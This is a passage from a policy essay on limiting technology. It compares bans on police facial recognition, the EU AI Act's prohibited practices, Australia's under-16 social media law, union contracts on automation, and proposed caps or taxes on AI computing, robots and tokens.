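Research on crime gives limited help in judging these decisions. Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities*, studied 268 cities from 1997 to 2020 and found lower rates of homicide and other violent crime after police adopted facial recognition, with no increase in racial disparities in arrests. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers had found larger disparities where police used it. Police departments that buy new software may also improve in other ways at the same time, which makes the software's effect hard to isolate. Neither paper measured what happens when a city bans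 a tool its police already use.

American cities were still moving both toward and away from bans in 2026. In Milwaukee, police told a public meeting in February that they were still sending images to other agencies for facial recognition matching, though they had no internal procedures for doing so, according to Morales and Gutierrez. The next day the department announced a moratorium on all use of the technology. The city's Fire and Police Commission had been considering an order to stop, according to *Facing Pushback, MPD Halts Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (Jannene 2026). The moratorium is a directive from the police chief, so a later chief could withdraw it without a public vote. The police union objected that banning the tool instead of supervising its use made it harder to solve violent crimes, according to FOX6's *Milwaukee Police Department facial recognition technology banned*.

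Lawton, Oklahoma, instead adopted rules before buying any facial recognition software. Biometric Update's *Police policy on facial recognition use earns OK in Lawton* reports that officers there may not arrest anyone based on a match alone, and that every search needs a case number and leaves a permanent record. Oklahoma City had approved buying a system from Clearview AI in July 2025.

Some councils have banned cameras that read number plates. Tempe, Arizona, did so in October 2026 by six votes to one. Staff who break the ban can be dismissed, and only another council vote can repeal it, according to FOX 10's *Tempe becomes first Arizona city to ban automated license plate reader cameras* (2026). The council in Bloomington, Indiana, voted the same month to ban plate readers, as well as surveillance cameras whose footage could reach outside agencies. The state and university police can keep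 using their own plate readers there, according to WFIU News' *Bloomington City Council nixes automated license plate readers* (2026).

### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The European Union can close some of these gaps because its law binds public bodies and companies in all its member states. Since February 2025, Article 5 of its AI Act has banned eight practices:

- manipulating or deceiving people in ways likely to cause significant harm
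- exploiting people's age, disability or poverty in ways likely to cause such harm
- scoring people on their behaviour or character, if this leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits
- building facial recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras
- inferring emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons
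- using biometric data to infer traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation
- identifying people in public places in real time for law enforcement, with exceptions

From 2 December 2026, amendments add AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material.

The last of the original eight bans has substantial exceptions. Police may use live identification to find missing or abducted people, prevent an imminent attack, or locate suspects in listed serious crimes. A member state must first pass a law permitting this, and a court or independent authority must normally approve each use beforehand. The Act regulates but does not ban police searches of recorded footage, so a search like those Milwaukee requested would usually fall outside Article 5.

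A company that breaks Article 5 of the EU AI Act risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Fines became possible only in August 2025, and many member states missed that month's deadline for naming the authorities that would impose them. Fines may also have little effect on a company outside Europe. Clearview AI built its database from photographs it collected online, and several European regulators fined it under older privacy law. France's regulator imposed €20 million in 2022, then another €5.2 million because the company had not shown that it was complying.

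### Therapy and dismissal

In August 2025 Illinois banned the use of AI to provide therapy or make therapeutic decisions. Licensed therapists may still use it for administrative work and, with a client's written consent, for tasks such as transcribing sessions. The state's professional regulator can fine offenders up to $10,000 per violation.

Therapy is hard to define, and the law exempts self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy, so a company can reduce its risk by changing how it describes a product. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that the app Earkick had stopped calling its chatbot an "empathetic AI counselor" and now called it a "chatbot for self care". Another app, Ash, blocked users in Illinois, but people there could still discuss their troubles with a general chatbot such as ChatGPT. The ban may therefore remove products designed for distressed people and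 leave those people with general-purpose ones.

The effect of California's ban on dismissal decisions made by AI alone, from September 2026, depends on the meaning of "alone". The governor had vetoed a broader bill on automated management a year earlier. The narrower rule should prevent dismissals that no person has considered, but the number that software recommends can keep growing. A manager who spends only a minute on each recommendation will seldom learn enough to disagree.

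EU privacy law restricts important decisions based solely on automated processing, so European judges have had to decide whether a human was meaningfully involved. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court found that Uber's human review was little more than symbolic when the company dismissed drivers for alleged fraud. A ban of this kind works better if employers must show that the reviewer had the time, evidence and authority to reach a different decision.

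### Australia's age limit as a test

Australia's minimum age of 16 for social media accounts tests whether a ban can free people from a product market trap like the one Bursztyn and colleagues studied among students. The law does not penalize children or their parents.

Platforms removed 4.7 million accounts in the first weeks of Australia's social media ban, more than two for every Australian aged 10 to 16, according to The Straits Times' *Australia social media ban hits 4.7 million teen accounts in first month*. The regulator later explained that this figure counts accounts, not children who lost access, as Social Media Today's *70% of teens in Australia still access social media despite bans* reported. Platforms had also stopped more than 310,000 children from gaining access.

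The regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, evaluated the law in *Early days, early insights* (2026), which compared the answers 803 children aged 10 to 15 and their parents gave before it took effect with those they gave about three months afterwards.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
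| Children who said most others their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Children who said those without it are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Parents who felt pressure to allow what other parents allow | 22.6% | 17.3% |
| Parents unaware that their child had used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Daily social media use fell only from about 60% to 58% after Australia's ban, according to The Straits Times' *Most Aussie teens still on social media 3 months after ban*. Staying on was easy for most children. Half of those who still had accounts said a platform had not asked them to confirm their age, 37% had listed their age as 16 or over, and 18% said a platform had estimated their age incorrectly.

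So far, then, Australia has mostly tested a partial ban, which can make the trap worse for those who comply. A child who loses her account while most of her classmates keep theirs faces the same kind of loss that made everyone join. In the earlier example of the campus app, a student was $10 worse off with the app than if nobody had it, and $40 worse off if she alone went without. If the loss from going without is proportional to the share of other students using the app, it falls only from about $34 to $33 when that share drops from 86% to 82%. She would want to leave only if the share fell below 25%.

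The change in what children and parents believe about their peers is more encouraging, because these beliefs help keep people in the trap. Peter Malinauskas, the state premier whose plan led to the national law, said in CBS News' *Australia's under-16 social media ban faces compliance challenges* that children use social media less with a "community standard" than they would without one. The survey answers are consistent with his claim, though they could partly reflect months of publicity about the law.

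In *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026) followed 408 adolescents and found a similar result on use. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose from 80% to 89% among those over 16. To isolate the law's effect, they compared adolescents just below 16 with those just above, who should otherwise be much alike, and found no clear difference.

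That comparison could easily have missed even a large effect, because the researchers had planned for a sample that could reliably detect a gap of 45 percentage points in daily use. The method also assumes that the law doesn't affect 16-year-olds. If users stay because their friends do, a ban that makes younger users leave will also give their 16-year-old friends less reason to stay, and the gap at the age limit will understate the ban's benefit.

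Most children in the eSafety survey reported little or no change in their wellbeing, and 65% said the restrictions had not affected them. Most of them were still using the platforms, so the survey provides little evidence of what a working ban would do. Even a working ban would probably have modest effects. Bilston, Brown and colleagues note in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* (2026) that broad reviews of the research have found only small associations between social media use and adolescents' mental health.

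It is also unclear whether the children are in a trap. Pew Research Center's *What Do Australians Think About Social Media Restrictions for Kids?* (2026) found that 82% of adults supported the restrictions, including 79% of those who use social media every day. But those adults were supporting restrictions on someone else. eSafety did not ask children in its survey whether they supported the law, but plans to do so in later rounds.

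The government has responded to weak compliance by raising the maximum fine, and in October 2026 the regulator was preparing a case against Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube, according to Stanciuc's *Social media ban* (2026). The law is also being challenged in the High Court, where Reddit said in November that it was a "profound restriction on political debate", as AsiaOne reported in *Reddit blasts 'inept' Australian social media ban as challenge airs in court* (2026). Goel's *Australia's new digital law could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) reports that Parliament passed a second law later that month, which requires platforms to assess the risks in their design and lets users choose a feed of posts from accounts they follow. This law is closer to the regulation of design features that Bursztyn and colleagues recommended, and it can help children who stay on the platforms.

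### Why some bans last

Bans seem to last longer when officials can easily recognise the banned use. An inspector can tell whether an employer has given a lie detector test, and the American ban on most such tests has been in force since 1988. An inspector would find it much harder to tell whether a chatbot is giving therapy or whether a manager has really reviewed a dismissal.

Bans also work better when they come before many people depend on the technology. Governments agreed in 1995 to ban lasers designed to blind soldiers, before armies relied on them. San Francisco's police had done little more than test facial recognition when the city banned it, and the ban was still in force six years later. By contrast, when Australia banned children from social media, more than half of them already had accounts, and so did the friends they wanted to reach.

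A ban is weaker if people can get what it forbids another way. Police barred from using facial recognition can ask a neighbouring department for a match, and Australian children barred from holding social media accounts can watch videos without logging in. The share of children using Pinterest, which the Australian restrictions did not cover, rose from 16.6% to 21.8%. Legislators can forbid officials to request or use outside results, but, as San Francisco found, somebody has to audit the requests.

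These are only a few cases, and politics also matters. New Orleans might have kept its ban if murders had been falling in 2022.

### The risk of deciding too early

A ban passed before people depend on a technology faces the Collingridge dilemma, because legislators still know little about what they are banning. In March 2025, five months before Illinois acted, researchers at Dartmouth published a randomised trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot. Symptoms among participants with depression fell by an average of 51%, much more than among people on a waiting list. The researchers monitored the conversations for safety, so the result does not apply to unsupervised apps, but it suggests that a permanent ban could deprive people of useful treatment.

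Legislators can reduce this risk by setting a date to reconsider. A sunset clause does this, but the ban ends if they fail to act. California's three-year ban on facial recognition in police body cameras ended this way in 2023, a day after Baltimore's ban expired. A scheduled review avoids this by leaving the ban in force. The European Commission must consider each year whether the list in Article 5 needs changing, and Australia must begin an independent review of its age limit within two years of the limit taking effect.

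A fully effective ban produces no evidence about how well the technology would have worked, but reviewers can get some from places that allow it under supervision. Lawton's permanent record of searches could eventually show how often matches are right and what they add to investigations. Milwaukee could use those results to reconsider its moratorium without first running searches on its own residents.

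## Collective agreements on automation and AI at work

Workers can also help decide how widely a technology should be used. A collective agreement is a binding contract between a union and one or more employers on pay and working conditions. It can set the terms for using a new technology once for thousands of jobs, so that workers don't each have to negotiate alone.

An actor on her own has little power to refuse to let a studio scan her to make a digital copy. SAG-AFTRA, the American screen actors' union, told members in *A.I. Consent* (2024) that a producer can refuse to hire someone who won't agree to a scan. If most actors up for a part agree, one who refuses will probably lose it. The union can set terms for everyone the studios scan, much as Mill's nine-hour law would have limited hours for every worker.

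A collective agreement on automation or AI is explicit and binding, but it often sets a price or a procedure without deciding how much automation there will be in total. Customers and future workers also have no vote on it.

### One employer or a whole industry

Suppose two terminals in a port can each move a container for $100 with crane operators or for $80 with automated cranes. If a union persuades only one terminal to keep its operators, the other can automate, charge $90 and take its rival's customers. If a collective agreement covers both terminals, neither loses business to the other by keeping its operators.

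Voluntary agreements among firms cannot stop over-automation in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, but a union can make it expensive for an employer to break an agreement, by striking or going to arbitration. American competition law also gives employers more freedom to agree on such terms with a union than among themselves.

### The West Coast docks in 1960

Before containers, American longshoremen loaded ships largely by hand, and their unions had won rules that limited the size of loads and required employers to hire extra men. In October 1960 the West Coast union gave up many of these rules in the *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), which the employers' association has published.

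Employers gained the right to change working methods and use labour-saving machines. They no longer had to pay longshoremen to handle the same cargo several times, and they could replace men in a ship's hold with machinery as long as four basic hold men stayed. If the union disagreed about how many men a new method needed, the employer could use its own number until the grievance procedure produced a decision.

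In return, employers paid $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million, for a total of $29 million. The fund was to pay for benefits such as early retirement and guarantee longshoremen a certain number of paid hours each week. The guarantee applied only if the new methods reduced their work, so they still bore the risk of a fall in trade. If the union broke the agreement by stopping work, employers could withhold up to $13,650 a day from the fund.

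The economist Paul Hartman, who studied the agreement in the 1960s, found that output per hour rose by roughly 40% in five years and that employers saved far more than they had paid in. Cargo also grew, partly because of the Vietnam War, so there was plenty of work and the hours guarantee was never needed. The two sides dropped the guarantee in 1966 and shared out the unused money. The early results therefore don't show whether the fund could have protected longshoremen if machines had quickly reduced their work.

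Containers later did reduce it. In 1971 and 1972, about 15,000 West Coast longshoremen struck for a total of 134 days in a dispute centred on mechanisation.

The 1960 guarantee covered only "present fully registered" men. The new methods also threatened the work of a second group, known as B men, who worked on the same docks but could take only the jobs that fully registered men had not taken.

### New York's printers in 1974

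New York's newspaper printers won a stronger guarantee. They set type on machines that cast it from molten metal, and by the 1970s computers could do the work with far fewer people. A 114-day strike in 1962 and 1963, partly over automation, had badly hurt the newspapers, and several closed in the next few years.

In 1974 the printers' union let the New York Times and the Daily News automate typesetting as they wished. In return, the papers promised about 1,800 printers jobs for life in an agreement that ran for 11 years. The Times stopped setting type with molten metal in 1978.

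The newspapers did not have to replace printers who left or retired. Both sides had in effect agreed that the trade would end, but only as fast as its current members left it. Most of the loss fell on people who might have become printers later.

### Hollywood's first AI terms

In 2023 the Writers Guild of America (WGA) and SAG-AFTRA went on strike against the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, which bargains for the major studios. The writers' strike lasted 148 days, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2023). Both unions won contracts that regulated AI across the studios the alliance represents.

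The writers' contract does not count AI as a writer. AI cannot receive a credit or reduce the credit a person gets. A studio that gives a writer an AI draft must tell her that AI wrote it and pay her the fee for a new script instead of the lower fee for a rewrite. She may use AI if the studio agrees, but the studio cannot require her to. The contract did not settle whether studios could use scripts to train AI, and the guild reserved the right to argue that they could not.

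The actors' contract focuses on digital replicas, copies of an actor's voice or likeness. A studio can make one by scanning an actor it has hired or by using existing recordings. The studio owns a replica made during the actor's employment, but cannot use it without her consent and, in most cases, further payment, according to SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Principal Basics* (2024).

To get a performer's consent, a studio must give a "reasonably specific" description of how it will use her digital replica. In a television series, it must do this for each episode. SAG-AFTRA expected arbitrators to insist on a specific description, but a studio could dispute how much detail "reasonably" requires.

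A studio that uses a digital replica of an actor must pay her for the days she would have worked in person, at her own daily rate or the union minimum, whichever is higher, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Releases Summary of Agreement, Including Details on AI Protections*. If her rate is $2,000 and the scenes would have taken five days to film, she gets $10,000, so the studio saves nothing on her pay. It may still save on sets, travel and crew. The studio also estimates the number of days itself, though it must do so in good faith. If it instead builds the replica from old recordings, it needs her consent, but the contract sets no minimum payment.

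The contract comes closer to setting a total for background actors. Studios already had to hire a minimum number of them on union terms each day, and digital copies do not count towards that number.

### What changed in 2026

The writers' new contract runs until May 2030 and keeps the 2023 protections. A studio must notify the guild if it sells an outside company a licence to train AI on writers' work (WGA, 2026). The guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including payment "if any".

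This rule covers only publicly available commercial systems that the outside company trains to create new material. A studio that trained its own private system on the same scripts would not have to give this notice. It would still have to discuss its use of generative AI with the guild at least twice a year if the guild asked.

The actors' negotiations focused on synthetic performers, AI-generated characters that do not copy a particular person. One of these, Tilly Norwood, had alarmed many actors in 2025. SAG-AFTRA was expected to propose that a studio using a synthetic performer pay the union what an actor would have earned, an idea nicknamed the "Tilly Tax". In TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, studio sources said this was unacceptable because studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. The Collingridge dilemma suggests, however, that the terms would have been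 easier to settle before studios depended on the technology.

Under SAG-AFTRA's new contract, a producer who wants to use a synthetic performer in a role that a person could play must notify the union, bargain with it and show that the synthetic brings "significant additional value" compared with both a union actor and a digital replica of that actor. If they cannot agree, the union can go to arbitration and seek more than an actor would have earned. More than 91% of voting members approved the contract, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*.

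The contract does not define "significant additional value". Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's national executive director, argued that this uncertainty will deter studios, because they risk damages if an arbitrator disagrees with them. But the union also faces a risk, because if an arbitrator accepted an ordinary saving in time as significant additional value, other studios would have good reason to try the same argument.

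The commitment is also weaker than a ban. In it, producers state that they "do not intend" to use synthetics in such roles without that added value, according to Screen Global Production's *SAG-AFTRA reveals details of new four-year deal with producers* (2026).

### The East Coast docks in 2025

Dockworkers on the East and Gulf Coasts won much stricter limits on automation. After a three-day strike in October 2024, nearly 99% of voting members approved a six-year contract that also raises top pay by 62%, according to Fortune (2025). It covers 24,000 workers, according to FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract*.

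The *Master Contract* published by USMX, the employers' group, bans fully automated terminals and container-handling equipment until the end of September 2030. It also bans remotely operated cranes for loading and unloading ships. An employer that wants other new technology must first notify the union and negotiate over how many people will work with it. If local talks fail after 120 days, the dispute goes to a joint committee and then to an arbitrator, which can take at least another three months.

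In 1960, West Coast employers could introduce new methods while a dispute continued. East Coast employers today usually have to wait for an agreement or a ruling, so delay favours the union.

The ban on full automation covers only equipment "devoid of human interaction", so employers may install new yard cranes that workers operate remotely. Each crane must have at least one operator when the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time, but local negotiators set the number of operators when it is serving only ships.

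The union had previously refused to accept even partial automation (The Maritime Executive, *ILA Members Ratify 6-Year Contract with Accommodations for Technology*). West Coast employers have more freedom to automate. In a letter about a Los Angeles terminal, the Pacific Maritime Association (2019), which represents them, wrote that recent contracts there had allowed automation.

Since 1960, East Coast shipping companies have also paid something like an automation tax, a royalty on containers that union members did not pack or unpack. An arbitration board set the first royalty at $1 a ton for ships designed largely for containers and 35 cents for conventional ships, because the container ships threatened more jobs. Either side could ask to change the rate if containers affected employment more or less than expected.

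That first royalty is still $1 a ton, so inflation has removed about nine-tenths of its value. The union has won more royalties since then, and the money now pays for extra wages and health care. The royalties compensate dockworkers for the use of containers but no longer give shipping companies much reason to use fewer of them.

### Whether employers comply

The East Coast contract lets the union request an independent audit of any technology that has been through the approval process. A terminal that breaks the rules must pay $10,000 a day, and the union can withhold labour if the terminal refuses to acknowledge the violation. That sum alone might not deter a large terminal, but a strike could cost it far more.

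The union had already acted on a suspected breach. In June 2024 it broke off national contract talks after accusing a terminal operator of using an automated gate to process trucks without union labour, including in Mobile, Alabama.

Arbitration can be slower than the technology it is supposed to control. In November 2025 an arbitrator ruled that the news company Politico had broken its contract with its journalists' union by introducing two AI tools without the notice and bargaining the contract required. One of the tools had produced live summaries of political events in 2024, so readers had seen them more than a year before the ruling.

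The overall effect of such agreements is harder to tell. American unions and employers do not have to send all their contracts to a public register, so any count of AI clauses is incomplete. In an OECD survey of employers and workers in manufacturing and finance in seven countries, workers were more positive about AI where employers consulted them or their representatives, but those employers may also treat their workers better in other ways.

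Unions do not always slow a technology down. The economist Filippo Belloc and colleagues found in 2023 that European workplaces with employee representatives were more likely than others to use advanced technologies. Workers may accept new machines more readily if they have some control over what happens next, as the West Coast longshoremen did in 1960. The 2023 finding is only a correlation, and it does not show what effect a clause about AI would have.

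### People outside the agreement

The people who negotiate an agreement have a reason to protect themselves first. The East Coast contract started new dockworkers at $27 an hour when experienced ones earned $45, and new workers need four qualifying years to reach the top rate. In Germany, the economist Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues similarly found in 2021 that manufacturing workers exposed to robots mostly stayed with their employers, while fewer young people found jobs in manufacturing. The study doesn't show that unions caused this, but the pattern is what one would expect if employers protected existing staff and hired fewer newcomers.

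Unions can reduce this problem by protecting positions instead of particular people. A New York newspaper could eliminate a printer's job when he retired, but an East Coast terminal must still have someone operate the crane after an operator retires, so the job can go to a newcomer. Protecting positions costs employers and their customers more if the crane can run without an operator. A sensible compromise may be to guarantee current workers' jobs and require employers to pay for training newcomers in work that will last.

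Most workers are also outside any such agreement. In 2024, about 6% of private-sector workers in the United States belonged to a union. Some other countries cover many more people by extending industry agreements to employers that took no part in negotiating them.

Spain's sector-wide agreement for banks, signed in 2021, gives employees a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. They can ask for a person to intervene, and banks must inform employee representatives about their use of AI in such decisions. But the agreement does not limit how much work banks automate. In the same year BBVA, one of the largest banks, agreed with unions to cut nearly 3,000 jobs, partly because customers were moving to online banking. Wide coverage therefore does little to control the total amount of automation if the agreement does not address it.

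Work can also move to where an agreement does not apply, and American dockworkers have already had to make a concession for this reason. Since 2015, the employers and the union have cut the combined charge from $5.10 a ton to 55 cents for cargo between certain southern American ports and the Caribbean region, because the full charge made it harder for shipping companies using union labour to compete on those routes.

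Union members repair the wheeled frames that carry containers by road, and the East Coast contract tries to stop shipping companies from avoiding union labor by selling the frames. It requires any buyer to keep using the union's members for repairs until September 2030, and to impose the same condition if it sells the frames before then. A similar clause could bind a new owner of a studio's film library or an AI system. But it could not stop customers from choosing a rival that never signed, just as a shipping company can send its cargo through a Canadian port that the contract does not cover.

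## Which quantity to cap or review in AI adoption

A union contract can set how many people must operate a crane, because anyone on the dock can count them. A legislature that wanted to limit AI across a whole economy would first have to decide what to count. Officials can count computer chips fairly easily, but the number of chips is a poor guide to whether students are still learning to write.

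### What makes a quantity worth counting

A good quantity to cap or review rises and falls with the harm, so limiting it limits the harm. Officials can measure it, and people cannot easily lower the figure without reducing the harm. It comes in units that users can divide among themselves. Anyone below the limit can use AI as they please, without explaining their purpose.

Sulphur dioxide came close to meeting all these conditions, but no measure of AI comes as close. In the table, training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to build a model. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes when people use it. An autonomous agent is an AI system that carries out a series of steps without a person directing each one.

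| Quantity | Harm it tracks best | How officials could measure it | Main way around it | Can users divide it? | Freedom below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Dangerous new abilities | Developers' reports, checked against their chips | Better algorithms | Yes, among a few developers | Users choose freely |
| Total computing stock | Overall speed of AI progress | Registers of chips | Smuggling, consumer chips | Yes | Owners choose freely, unless inspectors also check use |
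| Inference tokens | Total AI use | Sellers' billing records | Running a model on one's own machines | Yes | Buyers choose freely |
| Data centre power | Strain on the grid | Electricity meters | Private generators, moving abroad | Yes | Operators choose freely |
| Number of autonomous agents | Loss of oversight | No agreed unit | Giving one agent the work of ten | Poorly | Depends on the definition |
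| Share of tasks automated | Job displacement | Surveys or inspections of firms | Redefining a task | In theory | Firms must reveal how they work |
| Share of decisions without human review | Unchecked errors | Audits of a sample of decisions | Cursory approval | Poorly | Institutions must keep records |

Officials can count chips at the factory, tokens on bills and electricity at the meter without knowing what the customer used them for. Counting automated tasks or unreviewed decisions requires someone to look inside a firm and judge its work. The quantities most closely tied to AI's everyday harms therefore tend to be the most intrusive to measure.

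### Schools and jobs need different quantities

Suppose a school wants to keep students from losing skills by having AI do their work. Limiting training compute would not help, because existing models can write essays. Limiting tokens could make the problem worse. An answer to an algebra problem might take 300 tokens, while a lesson in which the AI asks questions and responds to the student's mistakes might take 3,000. A student with 30,000 tokens a month could have ten lessons or 100 answers, so a tight limit would push her towards the answers.

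A better quantity is the share of a student's marks that comes from supervised work done without AI. The school already knows this figure and can set a minimum for it. Students could still use AI at home, but those who let it do all their practice would find the supervised work harder.

A minimum would also reduce the pressure on families who would rather not use AI. If homework counts for 70% of the marks and AI raises a homework grade by 20 points, a student who goes without it falls 14 points behind her classmates overall. At 30%, she falls only 6 points behind. But teachers would have less room to give credit for long essays and projects, which are hard to supervise.

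The share of tasks that firms automate, the obvious quantity to cap or review for job displacement, depends on how each firm defines its tasks. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's layoff model uses this share, but a real firm can define its tasks to suit itself. An insurance clerk might read a claim, check the policy and write a letter. If AI writes the letter, the firm could report that it has automated a third of her tasks, or that a person still handles every claim.

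Tokens are easier to count but only loosely related to jobs. A laboratory might use billions of tokens to search for a drug without replacing anyone, while a call centre could replace 50 people using far fewer tokens. A token cap would restrict both uses.

Employment is closer to the harm, and governments already measure it through surveys and payroll records. Employment is also a better measure than layoffs, because a firm that stops hiring beginners may never dismiss anyone. But a government cannot issue tradable allowances for unemployment. It could use employment figures to judge whether AI is causing a problem and, if it decides to act, cap something else, such as tokens or robots.

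### Thresholds and pauses already in use

Existing laws use training compute to decide which developers have extra duties, but they do not limit it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risks. Its developer must assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A California law signed in September 2025 requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish safety information and report critical incidents. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the same threshold for reports to the federal government, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

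A developer who crosses one of these thresholds takes on more duties but can continue. The thresholds apply to each model separately, so they do not limit the total number of large models companies build. They are better suited to dangers from one powerful model than to harms that build up as millions of people use ordinary ones.

Pausing new data centre connections to the electricity grid does restrict an aggregate, at least locally. Texas and other places did this in 2026. Ireland's grid operator had largely stopped offering new data centre connections around Dublin several years earlier, and some developers responded by seeking gas supplies to generate their own electricity.

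Such a pause can protect other electricity users while the grid catches up, but it only weakly limits AI adoption. A student in Dublin can use a model running in another country, and more efficient chips let existing data centres do more work with the same power.

### Plan A's caps on computing and robots

The most ambitious proposal for capping AI is *AI 2040: Plan A* (AI Futures Project, 2026), a scenario offered as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, which delays superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from 2030 to 2040.

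In the scenario, the countries in the agreement cap growth in their production of robots and computing power at fourfold a year, and firms trade permits under the cap. In 2032 the American cap is 80 million robots and computing power equal to 5 billion H100s, a type of AI chip. Robot permits cost about $200,000 each, so 80 million of them would be worth $16 trillion, or about $47,000 for each of 340 million Americans. That is close to the $45,000 dividend the government pays each citizen that year in the scenario.

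These caps would save few jobs. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, described economic growth of about 85% a year by 2032–33 and only 8% of Americans in paid work by 2036–37. The plan is meant to give researchers time to make AI safe and to stop a few companies or governments from controlling it, while the dividend replaces lost wages. A legislature that mainly wanted to slow job losses would need a much lower cap on robots, and probably a limit on AI in offices too.

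There would be time to decide how many robots to allow. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that shortages of one precision part currently limit production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, roughly 30 times actual output. Even at that rate, factories would need 160 years to make 80 million. A cap might still be easier to agree on before robot owners have much to lose, but countries would have to decide how to divide it among themselves. If they based permits on the number of robots each country already had, the United States would probably object, because China has more.

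Inspectors can find most of the computing power relevant to AI, because about 99% of it is in large data centres that governments could require companies to declare, according to Rodriguez and Cox. Evading the cap with ordinary devices would also be hard. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a defence of the plan by one of its contributors, reports an estimate that training one leading model on such devices would take 5% to 10% of all the world's phones and computers. If production of consumer devices were on course to double, governments could cap that too, or require the devices to use chips that cannot train AI.

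Better algorithms are a more serious problem for a cap on computing power. In a 2025 study, Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute listed 36 algorithmic innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much computing power researchers had needed to develop each. About half could have been developed under a cap equal to the computing power used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019, or on hardware no more powerful than eight H100 chips.

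One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing. This could be true even if only a few innovations need huge computers, because those few may produce most of the improvement. Plan A also restricts research into more capable algorithms. Another commenter preferred to let that research continue but restrict the supply of chips much more tightly, and thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios.

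Another weakness of a cap on growth is that the total keeps rising. At fourfold growth a year, annual production would be 1,024 times as large after five years. If the agreement then collapsed, countries could race towards superintelligence with far more computing power than they had when they signed it. Plan A would therefore have governments destroy the newer data centres if the agreement broke down. That is much harsher than fining a utility for excess sulphur, and each country would have to trust its rival not to use this power for other reasons.

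The scenario's contributors don't expect governments to adopt it. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that individual authors put the chance of adoption at 3% to 15%, and that in their own analysis the agreement has about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years, or about 6% a year. Friedman objects that a scenario cannot test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs.

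### Is a cap on AI central planning?

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, objected that a plan this broad resembles "the worst versions of dirigiste central planning". In passages quoted in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, he wrote that a small elite would decide which research to permit, cap the world's computing power and robots, and create "state-administered scarcity rents". He also feared that governments would use their new powers for repression. He preferred trial and error, with precautionary rules for a narrow set of risks, such as those in biosecurity.

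The reply defending the plan said that AI companies would remain private and no single regulator would govern the world. It argued that the plan would allow more trial and error, because people would have about ten extra years to study AI and try different rules. In a comment below the reply, one of the plan's authors called cap and trade the "maximally libertarian" way to regulate, but accepted that any regulation is central planning in some sense. He added that limits on algorithms are harder to design this way.

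The paper is more convincing than Krier on dividing a fixed number of robots, because permit prices would do that, as they do for pollution allowances. Krier's objection is stronger against the research bans, because officials would have to judge whether each new training method was too dangerous.

He also has a point about scarcity rents. Permits worth $16 trillion would equal about half of US GDP in 2025. Whoever set the cap would control this source of income, and could reward supporters with permits or raise the cap before an election. A rule that paid the money equally to all citizens would limit this, but people who depended on the dividend might then resist any change that reduced it.

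*Plan A* is also vague about how governments would make these decisions. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points to a scene in which American and Chinese regulators disagree about a new kind of AI that learns on the job. The two presidents threaten and yell at each other until they agree to ban it. The critique argues that a real agreement should give countries a procedure for settling such disputes. One of the plan's authors replied that even unstructured bargaining would be better than the current situation, and invited critics to suggest something better.

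The same critique objects that the government could read almost anything people did with AI, because the plan gives inspectors access to data centres and guarantees private use for only a small share of computing power. Astral Codex Ten compares the proposed chip rules to American controls on medicines such as Xanax, which require factories and pharmacies to register and submit to inspections. The comparison is reasonable for counting chips, but less so for checking what the chips do, since drug inspectors do not read patients' private correspondence. The author who replied said the plan would still work with much more private use.

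### Limits and taxes on the use of AI

A cap can also apply to the computing operations that companies use to run AI models. In January 2026, Marco Bornstein and Amrit Singh Bedi proposed a cap-and-trade system for these operations. In their model, this reduces computation, and they hoped it would also cut emissions and help universities and small firms compete.

A cap on computing is better suited to limiting energy use than job displacement. Suppose a company has an allowance of 100 units of computing and needs one unit to process an insurance claim. If it makes its model twice as efficient, it can process 200 claims within the same allowance. The cap has made AI less wasteful, but AI now does twice as much of the clerks' work.

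A tax on tokens would come closer to taxing work done by AI. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI’s Economic Risks*, argued for research on surcharges added to what customers pay to use a model. They were concerned that automation would shrink tax revenue, lower living standards and leave citizens with less power. Because the tax would apply where people use AI, a country with no data centres could still collect it. An earlier version of the paper, *Token Taxes*, outlined staged audits to enforce the tax.

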